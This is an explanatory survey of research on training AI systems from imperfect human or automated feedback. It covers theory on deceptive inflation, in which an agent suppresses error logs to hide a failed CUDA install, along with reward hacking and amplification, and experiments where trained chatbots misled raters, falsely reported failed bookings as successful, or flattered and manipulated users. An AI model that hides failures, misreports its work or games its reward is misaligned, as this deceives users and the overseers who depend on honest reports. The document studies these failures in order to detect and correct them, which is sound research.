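The theorem doesn't apply when the best policy also looks best to raters, which can happen even if they misjudge it. In one example from Lang and colleagues, raters overrate the action that training selects, but it is still the best action available. A large label error therefore harms training only if it changes which policy looks best.

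### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, which lets programs use a graphics card for computing. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop or try to install CUDA. If it tries, it can use normal logging, which reports success or failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so these subtract a further r.

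If the log reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − r = −4 − r. Let u be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. The silent log then appears to be worth

(1 − u) × 1 + u × (−4 − r) = 1 − u(5 + r).

A failure that the agent reports openly is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore pays as long as 1 − u(5 + r) is greater than −4, or

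u < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, hiding a failure earns the agent a better rating than reporting it unless the rater is at least 83% sure that the agent hid one. A rater who is 70% sure still values the silent log at −3.2, compared with −4 for the honest report. The threshold is lower for raters who dislike hidden failures more, falling to 50% if r is 5 and to 20% if r is 20.

The table shows average returns when r is 1 and CUDA installs successfully half of the time.

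| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. At 90%, it selects open logging, which is truly best.

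More suspicion does not always improve training. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying CUDA with open logging averages −2.5. But a rater with 90% suspicion sees stopping as a likely cover-up and values it at −4.4. The result is overjustification, where training selects the open attempt because it proves that the agent isn't hiding anything, even though it will probably fail.

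An agent that tries to install CUDA and hides any errors produces the same silent log as one that stops, unless the installation succeeds, in which case its log looks much better. Hiding errors therefore looks better to raters than stopping, however suspicious they are, so training would not lead to the right answer here.

In the paper's other example, the agent installs Python, worth 1, and then tries to install NumPy, a package worth 5. A failure reduces the return by 1. Normal logging reports only errors, so an empty log after the Python step may mean that NumPy installed successfully. The agent can also choose detailed logging, which confirms success but reduces the return by 1 because the rater dislikes reading it. If the NumPy installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it with normal logging, for an average return of 3.

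A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 5.5. The agent can get that rating every time by stopping after Python, so it learns to stop. A rater who is only 10% sure values the silent log at 1.5, and the agent learns to use detailed logging. Again, no level of trust makes the best policy look best, because a quiet installation looks the same as stopping when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

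### Feedback that fits more than one set of values

These failures happen partly because the algorithm wrongly assumes that raters see everything. A developer who knew what raters believed when they saw each log could try to infer their values from their choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The true return is 11 in both cases. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks the two cases are equally likely. From the rater's choices, we can then infer only that the average return is 11. Returns of 1 for normal logging and 21 for suppressed errors would fit those choices equally well, and a system trained on those returns would learn to suppress errors.

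They prove that a different return function fits the feedback if and only if it equals the true one plus a constant and a change that meets two conditions. The change must average zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation, and it must come from rewards attached to individual states, as the true returns do. They call the set of these changes the *ambiguity*.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. From other logs, such as those of failed installations with and without Python, the developer can infer the value of installing Python, and therefore of stopping after it. The developer can then solve for the value of a quiet success. If the silent log is worth 5.5, stopping is worth 1 and the rater is 90% sure of success, that value is (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6. The calculation resembles the one that converts an arrest risk into a crime risk, with the rater's belief in place of the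 detection rate.

The researchers tested the correction on four versions of the two examples, using a simulated rater and r = 1. Standard training failed in all four. Training that modeled the rater's limited view found the best policy in three of them. The returns in the table follow from the rewards given above.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard training | Training that models the rater's view | Best possible return |
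|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors (3.0) | Hides errors (3.0) | 3.5 |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly (−2.5) | Stops (1.0) | 1.0 |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops (1.0) | Installs quietly (3.0) | 3.0 |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Uses detailed logging (2.5) | Installs quietly (3.0) | 3.0 |

The failure in the first row comes from the ambiguity about suppressed errors. The second row has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its success to luck. The theory could therefore have guaranteed only the two NumPy results.

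Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. If there is ambiguity, the correction can make the resulting policy worse. In one of their examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than training on appearances does.

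### Modeling what raters notice

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler model of raters, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events behind a log. In their model, raters think about *features*, such as whether code is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. A rater's score is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present.

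In one example, a rater scores four pieces of code, one of which contains a security vulnerability that the rater doesn't notice. Since the rater has never knowingly scored a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how bad one is, and even values that reward vulnerabilities would fit the feedback.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice, solves the problem. In an invented example, the rater gives valid code a score of 2 and valid code with a visible vulnerability a score of −3, so a vulnerability must lower the score by 5. A developer who knows that the rater missed a vulnerability in an earlier piece of code can then correct its score from 2 to −3, even though the rater never changed their mind about that code.

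In general, raters' beliefs about the outputs they see must together cover every mix of features that could occur. Raters can miss a kind of problem often, as long as they sometimes catch it and the developer knows when they miss it. Similarly, researchers in the diabetes study corrected a model trained on diagnoses because they knew how many cases doctors miss. Prior knowledge about raters' values can also fill a gap in coverage. Lang and Forré describe a child who rates stories with four features. If children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three ratings are enough to work out how much the child values each feature.

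The developer still has to find out what raters miss. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model to represent the features of an output, and an adapted version of that model to represent the features a rater would notice. The adapted version might be an earlier, weaker copy, or the same model instructed to think like a typical rater. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it. It is also unclear whether a model that imitates people's answers internally represents what those people miss.

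### How training multiplies errors

So far, reward models resemble risk scores with badly measured labels, but people use them differently. A defendant stays the same whatever risk score the judge reads, whereas a developer uses a reward model to change the AI system until its outputs score well. This is closer to the situation of the pretrial staff whose pay depends on how many clients appear in court.

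Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of an agent's outputs are honest, deserve a score of 5 and get it. The other 1% contain a hidden failure, deserve a 1 and get a 7. In a test on ordinary outputs, the reward model would be right 99% of the time. But if the developer generates 100 outputs for each task and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it contains a hidden failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The average score rises from 5.0 to 6.3, while the average true quality falls from 5.0 to 2.5.

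*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this *amplification*. The AI system doesn't need to understand the reward model's weakness, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make the errors common. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality early in training, but this correlation breaks down later, when the AI system produces outputs unlike those that people rated.

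Where a reward model's errors occur therefore matters more than their average size. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the best-known harmful error is a high score for a bad output. If that output scores higher than the best one, training can end up favoring it. A middling score for a bad output can do subtler harm by stalling training before the model reaches better outputs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a more general result that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. A reward is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true return. When the range of possible policies is rich enough, every imperfect reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies equally or ranks them exactly as the true return does. When there are only finitely many policies, some imperfect rewards are not hackable. Even when a reward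 is hackable, the result shows only that a harmful switch exists, and training may never make that switch.

An AI system can also affect how observable its own work is. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies actions by an AI assistant, such as suppressing error messages, that leave a person with less information than another available action would. The detection rate in the arrest equation depended mostly on police and victims, but here it depends partly on the system being trained. An estimate of the detection rate from before training may therefore be much too high afterward.

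### Why a fixed discount may fail

The earlier formula for combining two estimates gave less weight to a prediction with a large systematic error. Discounting every reward model score by the same factor, however, leaves the outputs in the same order. If we halved every score, the score of the policy that hides CUDA errors would drop from 4.5 to 2.25 and that of open logging from 3.5 to 1.75, so training would still select hiding. Moving every score halfway to the average would not change the order either.

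A discount can matter when training weighs the score against something else. Developers often penalize an AI system for drifting away from its original behavior. Under the usual form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the invented example, outputs that hide a failure score 2 points more than honest ones. With λ = 0.25, their share grows from 1% to 97%. Halving the scores limits their share to 36%, but it would equally limit a rare output that scored 2 points more because it was better.

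The right discount is also hard to know in advance. It depends on the average squared error, b², which in the invented example is 0.36 for the agent's ordinary outputs and about 23 for the best of 100. A developer who measured b² before training would give the score far too much weight.

Collecting more of the same feedback doesn't help. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training on checkable rewards, which come from an automatic test instead of a person. They assume that the test accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Reward can then rise while correctness falls. For example, the test might accept 50% of answers at first, a tenth of them wrong, and later accept 60%, three-tenths of them wrong. The share of all answers that are correct would then fall from 45% to 42%.

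Moya and colleagues prove that the records of such training look the same whether or not any accepted answers are wrong, so no monitoring method that relies only on these records can detect the errors. Adding more records doesn't help, just as more arrest data can't reveal how many crimes police missed. No adjustment that uses only these records, including a penalty for drifting from the original behavior, can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones.

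### Penalties, worst cases and audits

Li and colleagues propose adding a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception. A separate verifier checks each report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. They prove that this removes the agent's incentive to deceive if the verifier is perfect and the average penalty is larger than what the agent gains from raters' errors. Another theorem allows for limited mistakes by the verifier.

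In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks better than open logging by 1 unit on average. Half of all attempts fail, so a monitor that caught every hidden failure would have to deduct more than 2 units for each one to make hiding errors worse than logging them. If it caught one in five, it would have to deduct more than 10. The right penalty depends on how much the agent gains by hiding errors and how often the monitor catches it, so no fixed percentage of the score would suit every case. The method also relies on giving someone a fuller view, so it makes the target more observable instead of adjusting for how unobservable it is.

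Developers can also train against many possible rewards at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this with every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward. A court that knows only a range for the detection rate faces a similar choice. If a rater's suspicion could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, hiding CUDA errors looks worth between 3.3 and 4.5, while open logging is always worth 3.5. A developer who compares the worst cases would correctly choose open logging. But considering a range of rewards doesn't help much if all of them share the same error. When CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the same rule selects an open attempt, although the agent should stop.

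Moya and colleagues assume that a developer can audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are correct, and they use the findings to adjust training. They prove that the adjustment makes wrong answers less likely and correct ones more likely, provided it is strong enough to outweigh the original reward's push toward errors. The guarantee covers only the AI system's current behavior, so the developer has to keep auditing new outputs as training changes them.

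## Experiments with raters who cannot check the work

Lang and colleagues proved that training can favor agents that hide their failures (deceptive inflation), but measuring how often this happens with real raters requires experiments. These need tasks on which raters see too little to judge the work, while the researchers know the truth from another source, such as an answer key.

### Raters with three minutes

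Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early and influential experiment of this kind. They trained one small language model to answer reading questions and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to each reading question was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

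The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and the other learned from people's judgments of similar reading answers. For programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
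|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, worse than chance.

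The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become less diligent. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was easier to read and its rater found the error.

These results support premise 1 of the argument for weighting by observability, which is that a model learns its label instead of its target. They also show that label error grew during training.

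### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut each story to about a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

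They then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people short of time cannot check long documents either. They also said popular training software often truncates text.

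Withholding the story from the rater is a fair way to study partial observation, but the model being trained could not read most of the story either. It usually had no way to find the right answer, so it could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. For a model that knows the answer, telling the truth may be the easiest way to convince people. Separating the effect of the rater's limited view from that of the model's would require showing the full story to the model and hiding it from the reward model, which neither team did. In one comparison, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with actual correctness. The resulting model was more accurate and misled raters far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward was at least part of the cause.

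The reading experiment therefore no longer establishes that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading without making them more accurate. The raters did make mistakes, but they were judging models that had barely seen the text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with raters. The programming result holds up better. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

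Some newer experiments have found similar failures with AI raters. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an AI model judged from images whether a robot had completed an assembly task. The rater often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training on imperfect automated rewards and found that, in some settings, training created failures the models did not have before.

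### Feedback from users

A model usually has little information about paid raters, but users reveal a good deal about themselves while they chat. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit this information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and compared its behavior before and after training.

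In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the error and tends to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentions it. In training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. The incentive is the same as in the CUDA example.

In one setting, simulated users who could see everything told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable" in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified the gameable users by cues in their background information, and still did so when that information did not describe them as gullible.

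This bears on premises 2 and 3. The gap between label and target varied among users of the same chatbot, and standard tests did not reveal it. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). Reading real conversations might not have helped much either, since a developer who read 100 at random would have a 13% chance of finding no gameable user.

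Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying and learned to discourage the booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows that a small minority of users who reward bad behavior could be enough to teach it to a model. It cannot show how many real people would reward such behavior, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to do so.

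Meta has tested a similar signal on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about one message in a thousand. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a model, keeping those two weights at 0.7 and 0.3 and setting the Love weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

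Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the large one. Helpfulness scores fell slightly with the small weight and more with the large one, while safety scores fell by similar amounts with both. Han and colleagues warn that optimizing too strongly for the Love score leads a model to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

This is one of the few experiments that vary the weight, as recommended in premise 4. A small weight on a poor signal did little harm. But Meta also measured helpfulness and safety with reward models, so the true harm could be larger or smaller.

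*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper from Meta, is more cautious about training on user feedback. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model of their ratings favored long answers over questions. They also tend to react at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and the paper links this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. After a failed experiment, the team decided not to train directly on these signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

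### Rating the same advice twice

The studies so far compare raters' opinions with an answer key or another score. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues had the same person rate the same conversation before and after learning the outcome. This tests observability most directly, because only the rater's information changes.

The researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, using feedback from an AI model playing the customer. For one version, the AI customer rated each conversation immediately. For the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought had the required 8K resolution. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the conversation again and decided whether to return the item.

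| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an item that fails the requirement. Customers of the first chatbot would therefore have done better on average to buy nothing. But a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, with the worse one rated slightly higher.

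The hindsight method works because a chatbot that makes a customer too hopeful about a television still cannot change the television's resolution. The simulated outcomes can contain errors, but as long as those errors are unrelated to what the chatbot says, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

The experiment supports premise 1 because each chatbot improved on the kind of rating that trained it. It also counts against using a fixed discount, because the immediate rating was too high by 1.09 points for one chatbot and by almost nothing for the other, even though the people, products and question were of the same kind.

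Hindsight ratings are incomplete too, because people who bought nothing received no new information. Their second rating could not reflect a good product that the chatbot had talked them out of buying. The shoppers also had nothing of their own at stake, and an AI model supplied all the training feedback. The result shows what better information can do in a simple shop, where one fact determines whether the advice was good.

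*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern in a similar marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but the chatbot made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

The evidence from real conversations is thinner. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) installed a browser extension for eight regular users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It asked them to rate a conversation immediately and again when a related email arrived, about 44 hours later on average. Of the 71 conversations rated both times, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant said she had repeated a chatbot's incorrect claim about a workplace policy to colleagues before one of them told her that the policy no longer existed.

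The drop in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and trust was the only one of five qualities that changed significantly. If the five tests were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 23% chance of at least one significant result. Participants left their early accuracy rating unchanged in 48 of the 71 conversations, but most of the conversations were about homework, and an email is weak evidence that anyone had found out whether the answer was right.

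### Rater accuracy on easy and hard cases

A developer who wants to weight feedback by its reliability needs to know how often raters are right, and on which cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked ordinary online workers and an AI rater, both with web search, to check whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot, was accurate. More careful human raters had already supplied the correct labels.

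The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. Low confidence marks sentences that are hard for the AI. The figures in the last row follow from those in the other two.

| Sentences | AI rater correct | People correct, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
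| The other 1,638 | About 92% | About 82% |

On the hard sentences, the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and people's by about 11. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the hard sentences. If they had chosen sentences on which people were unsure, the pattern might have been reversed.

Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and people's verdicts otherwise gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. This supports premise 4, provided the premise takes the available alternatives into account. But the choice between verdicts depended on a confidence score that the researchers had checked against correct labels, and nobody could have made that choice just from how hard it is to observe whether a sentence is true.

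Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when people saw web evidence that the AI had found but not its verdict. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on hard sentences that the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged wrongly.

These benefits did not last. By a later round, individual workers' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a clear difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An estimate of rater reliability can therefore go out of date when the raters change, as well as when training changes the model.

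A chatbot's explanations may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition math problems, some with the model's explanation and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each figure covers 152 judgments, so the difference is only four judgments and could easily be chance. The students did well in both conditions because they could work through the problems themselves.

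Zhu and colleagues then used AI raters to compare models at different stages of training. For Tulu 3.1 8B, an open model, they looked at wrong answers to grade-school math problems that a rater had accepted as correct without seeing an explanation. When raters saw the explanation, they caught 72% of these errors from the model before it was trained on preference comparisons, but only 60% from the model after that training. Across seven models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less useful for judging their answers, mainly when the answers were wrong.

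Raters may miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors even if the model hasn't learned to mislead anyone. Stronger models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are probably on hard questions, where raters are also more likely to go wrong. The total harm may still fall. In an invented example, an older model is wrong 40% of the time and raters accept 30% of its errors, while a newer model is wrong 10% of the time and raters accept 60% of its errors. Users would accept a wrong answer 12% of the time with the older model and 6% of the time with the newer one. But a developer would learn less from each rating of the newer model, because raters would miss most of the errors that training still needs to correct.

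The training experiments by Wen, Williams and Liang and their colleagues used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The effect sizes they found are therefore a poor guide to current systems, even where the mechanism still applies.

When there is no answer key, researchers often check whether raters agree. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), raters agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target to compare against, and less on two open-ended tasks. This fits premise 3, but agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians read 234 answers from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and agreed on 93.6% of them. Yet when researchers had manipulated the model into leaving out a disease, the physicians flagged almost none of the answers, because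 nothing in the text showed that anything was missing.

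## Giving checkable rewards more weight than human judgements

Developers who know that raters miss errors can train on checkable rewards instead, such as whether an answer matches the answer key or whether a program passes its test cases. If a developer should rely on the better signal, checkable rewards seem to deserve more weight than human judgements wherever they exist. Some developers have trained models this way, and at least one caused problems by giving human judgements more weight.

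### How DeepSeek-R1 divided its rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) also describes R1-Zero, a companion model whose rewards came only from fixed rules. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for using the required format. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. In competitive programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

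The researchers didn't use reward models for these subjects because they had seen AI systems learn to exploit such models during long training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have used a lot of computing power. Exploitation would be a concern even if a reward model's errors were rare at the start, because training can make the wrongly rewarded outputs more common.

R1-Zero was weak at things the reward rules did not measure. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, its text was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives predicts such neglect, but R1-Zero had also skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers, which may explain much of the weakness. For R1, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning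 easier to follow.

R1 also learned from reward models, but only on general requests and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers found that more steps with reward models could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted.

Most of the judgments behind the helpfulness score came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. The researchers used it to compare pairs of replies, repeated each comparison four times and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The resulting reward model was a proxy for V3's judgments, which were themselves a proxy for what users would want. It scored only the final summary of each reply, while a separate safety model also evaluated the reasoning.

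The table shows R1's benchmark results across its stages. The first two benchmarks have checkable answers, and the last two use an AI judge to compare replies.

| Model and latest training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: rules only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| R1, after fine-tuning on conversational examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
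| R1, after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 63.5% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| R1, after fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1, after the final stage with reward models | 79.8% | 65.9% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

In 400 steps, the final stage raised the AI judges' scores by 25 and 17 points without visibly harming R1's mathematics or programming. But the researchers had prompted V3 in ArenaHard's format to produce the training labels, so the benchmark and the reward model probably reward some of the same qualities. The gain shows that R1 learned to write replies that AI judges score more highly, but it is weaker evidence that people found the replies more useful.

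Limiting the number of steps also works in a case where shrinking the scores would not. DeepSeek's training method has the model write 16 answers to each question and grades every answer against the other 15 and itself:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward and A is how strongly training pushes toward it. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, A is 1.73 for the good answers and −0.58 for the others. Halving every reward also halves the average and the standard deviation, so A stays the same. A discount on the reward model's score would matter only relative to other rewards for the same reply, such as the one for consistent language. A developer who uses this method and wants to trust a signal less has to train on it for fewer steps or on fewer questions.

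### ChatGPT's thumbs-up reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become very sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights affect how the models behave. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

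OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the existing rewards favor a frank reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and three separate changes each shift the balance toward flattery by 0.4 points. The frank reply still wins by 0.6 after any one change, so testing the changes one at a time would reveal no problem. With all three changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.2. Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions varied the weight of one user signal and measured the result at each setting. This is a good way to find that signal's tipping point, but it would miss a combined effect like the one above.

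The episode shows that a developer can unintentionally reduce the weight of a good signal by adding others. It is not a clean comparison of checkable rewards with human judgements, because OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and got positive results from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the product. But a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over problems that it can't measure precisely. The testers' impressions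 were harder to quantify than the user data, but they were a better guide because they came from a different source than the reward.

A thumbs-up directly records that a user liked a reply, but it is only a proxy for whether the reply was good for the user. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer might reasonably trust complaints more than praise, because flattery earns praise and rarely draws complaints.

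### Lowering the reward where models disagree

Adjusting one weight for a whole signal is crude, since the signal may be reliable for most outputs and badly wrong for a few. A developer can instead train several reward models on the same comparisons, starting each from different random settings, and use

adjusted reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose five reward models all give one reply a 5, and give another reply 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1. The second reply has the higher average, 6, but its scores have a variance of 13.6. With λ = 0.1, its adjusted reward is 4.6, so training favors the first reply. Unlike a fixed discount, this penalty can change the order of the outputs.

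*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that penalties of this type greatly reduced reward hacking, even with random errors added to a quarter of the training labels. Random errors are the favorable case because each reward model tends to make different mistakes. If every rater overlooked the same hidden failures, all five models would learn to give those outputs a 7, and the variance and the penalty would both be zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) similarly found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Disagreement measures how uncertain the models are about the label, but when the target is poorly observed, the larger uncertainty is usually about how far the label is from the target.

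### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

When a developer knows how often a test goes wrong, the equation that linked arrests to crimes can correct the reward. Let R be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails, s the probability that a correct answer passes, and f the probability that a wrong one does. The corrected reward is

(R − f) / (s − f).

The corrected reward, averaged over many answers, equals the share of answers that are correct, provided that s and f are accurate and s is larger than f. For example, if a test passes 95% of correct answers (s = 0.95) and 15% of incorrect ones (f = 0.15), a pass is worth 1.06 and a fail is worth −0.19. If 40% of a system's answers are correct, 47% will pass, and the corrected rewards will average 0.40.

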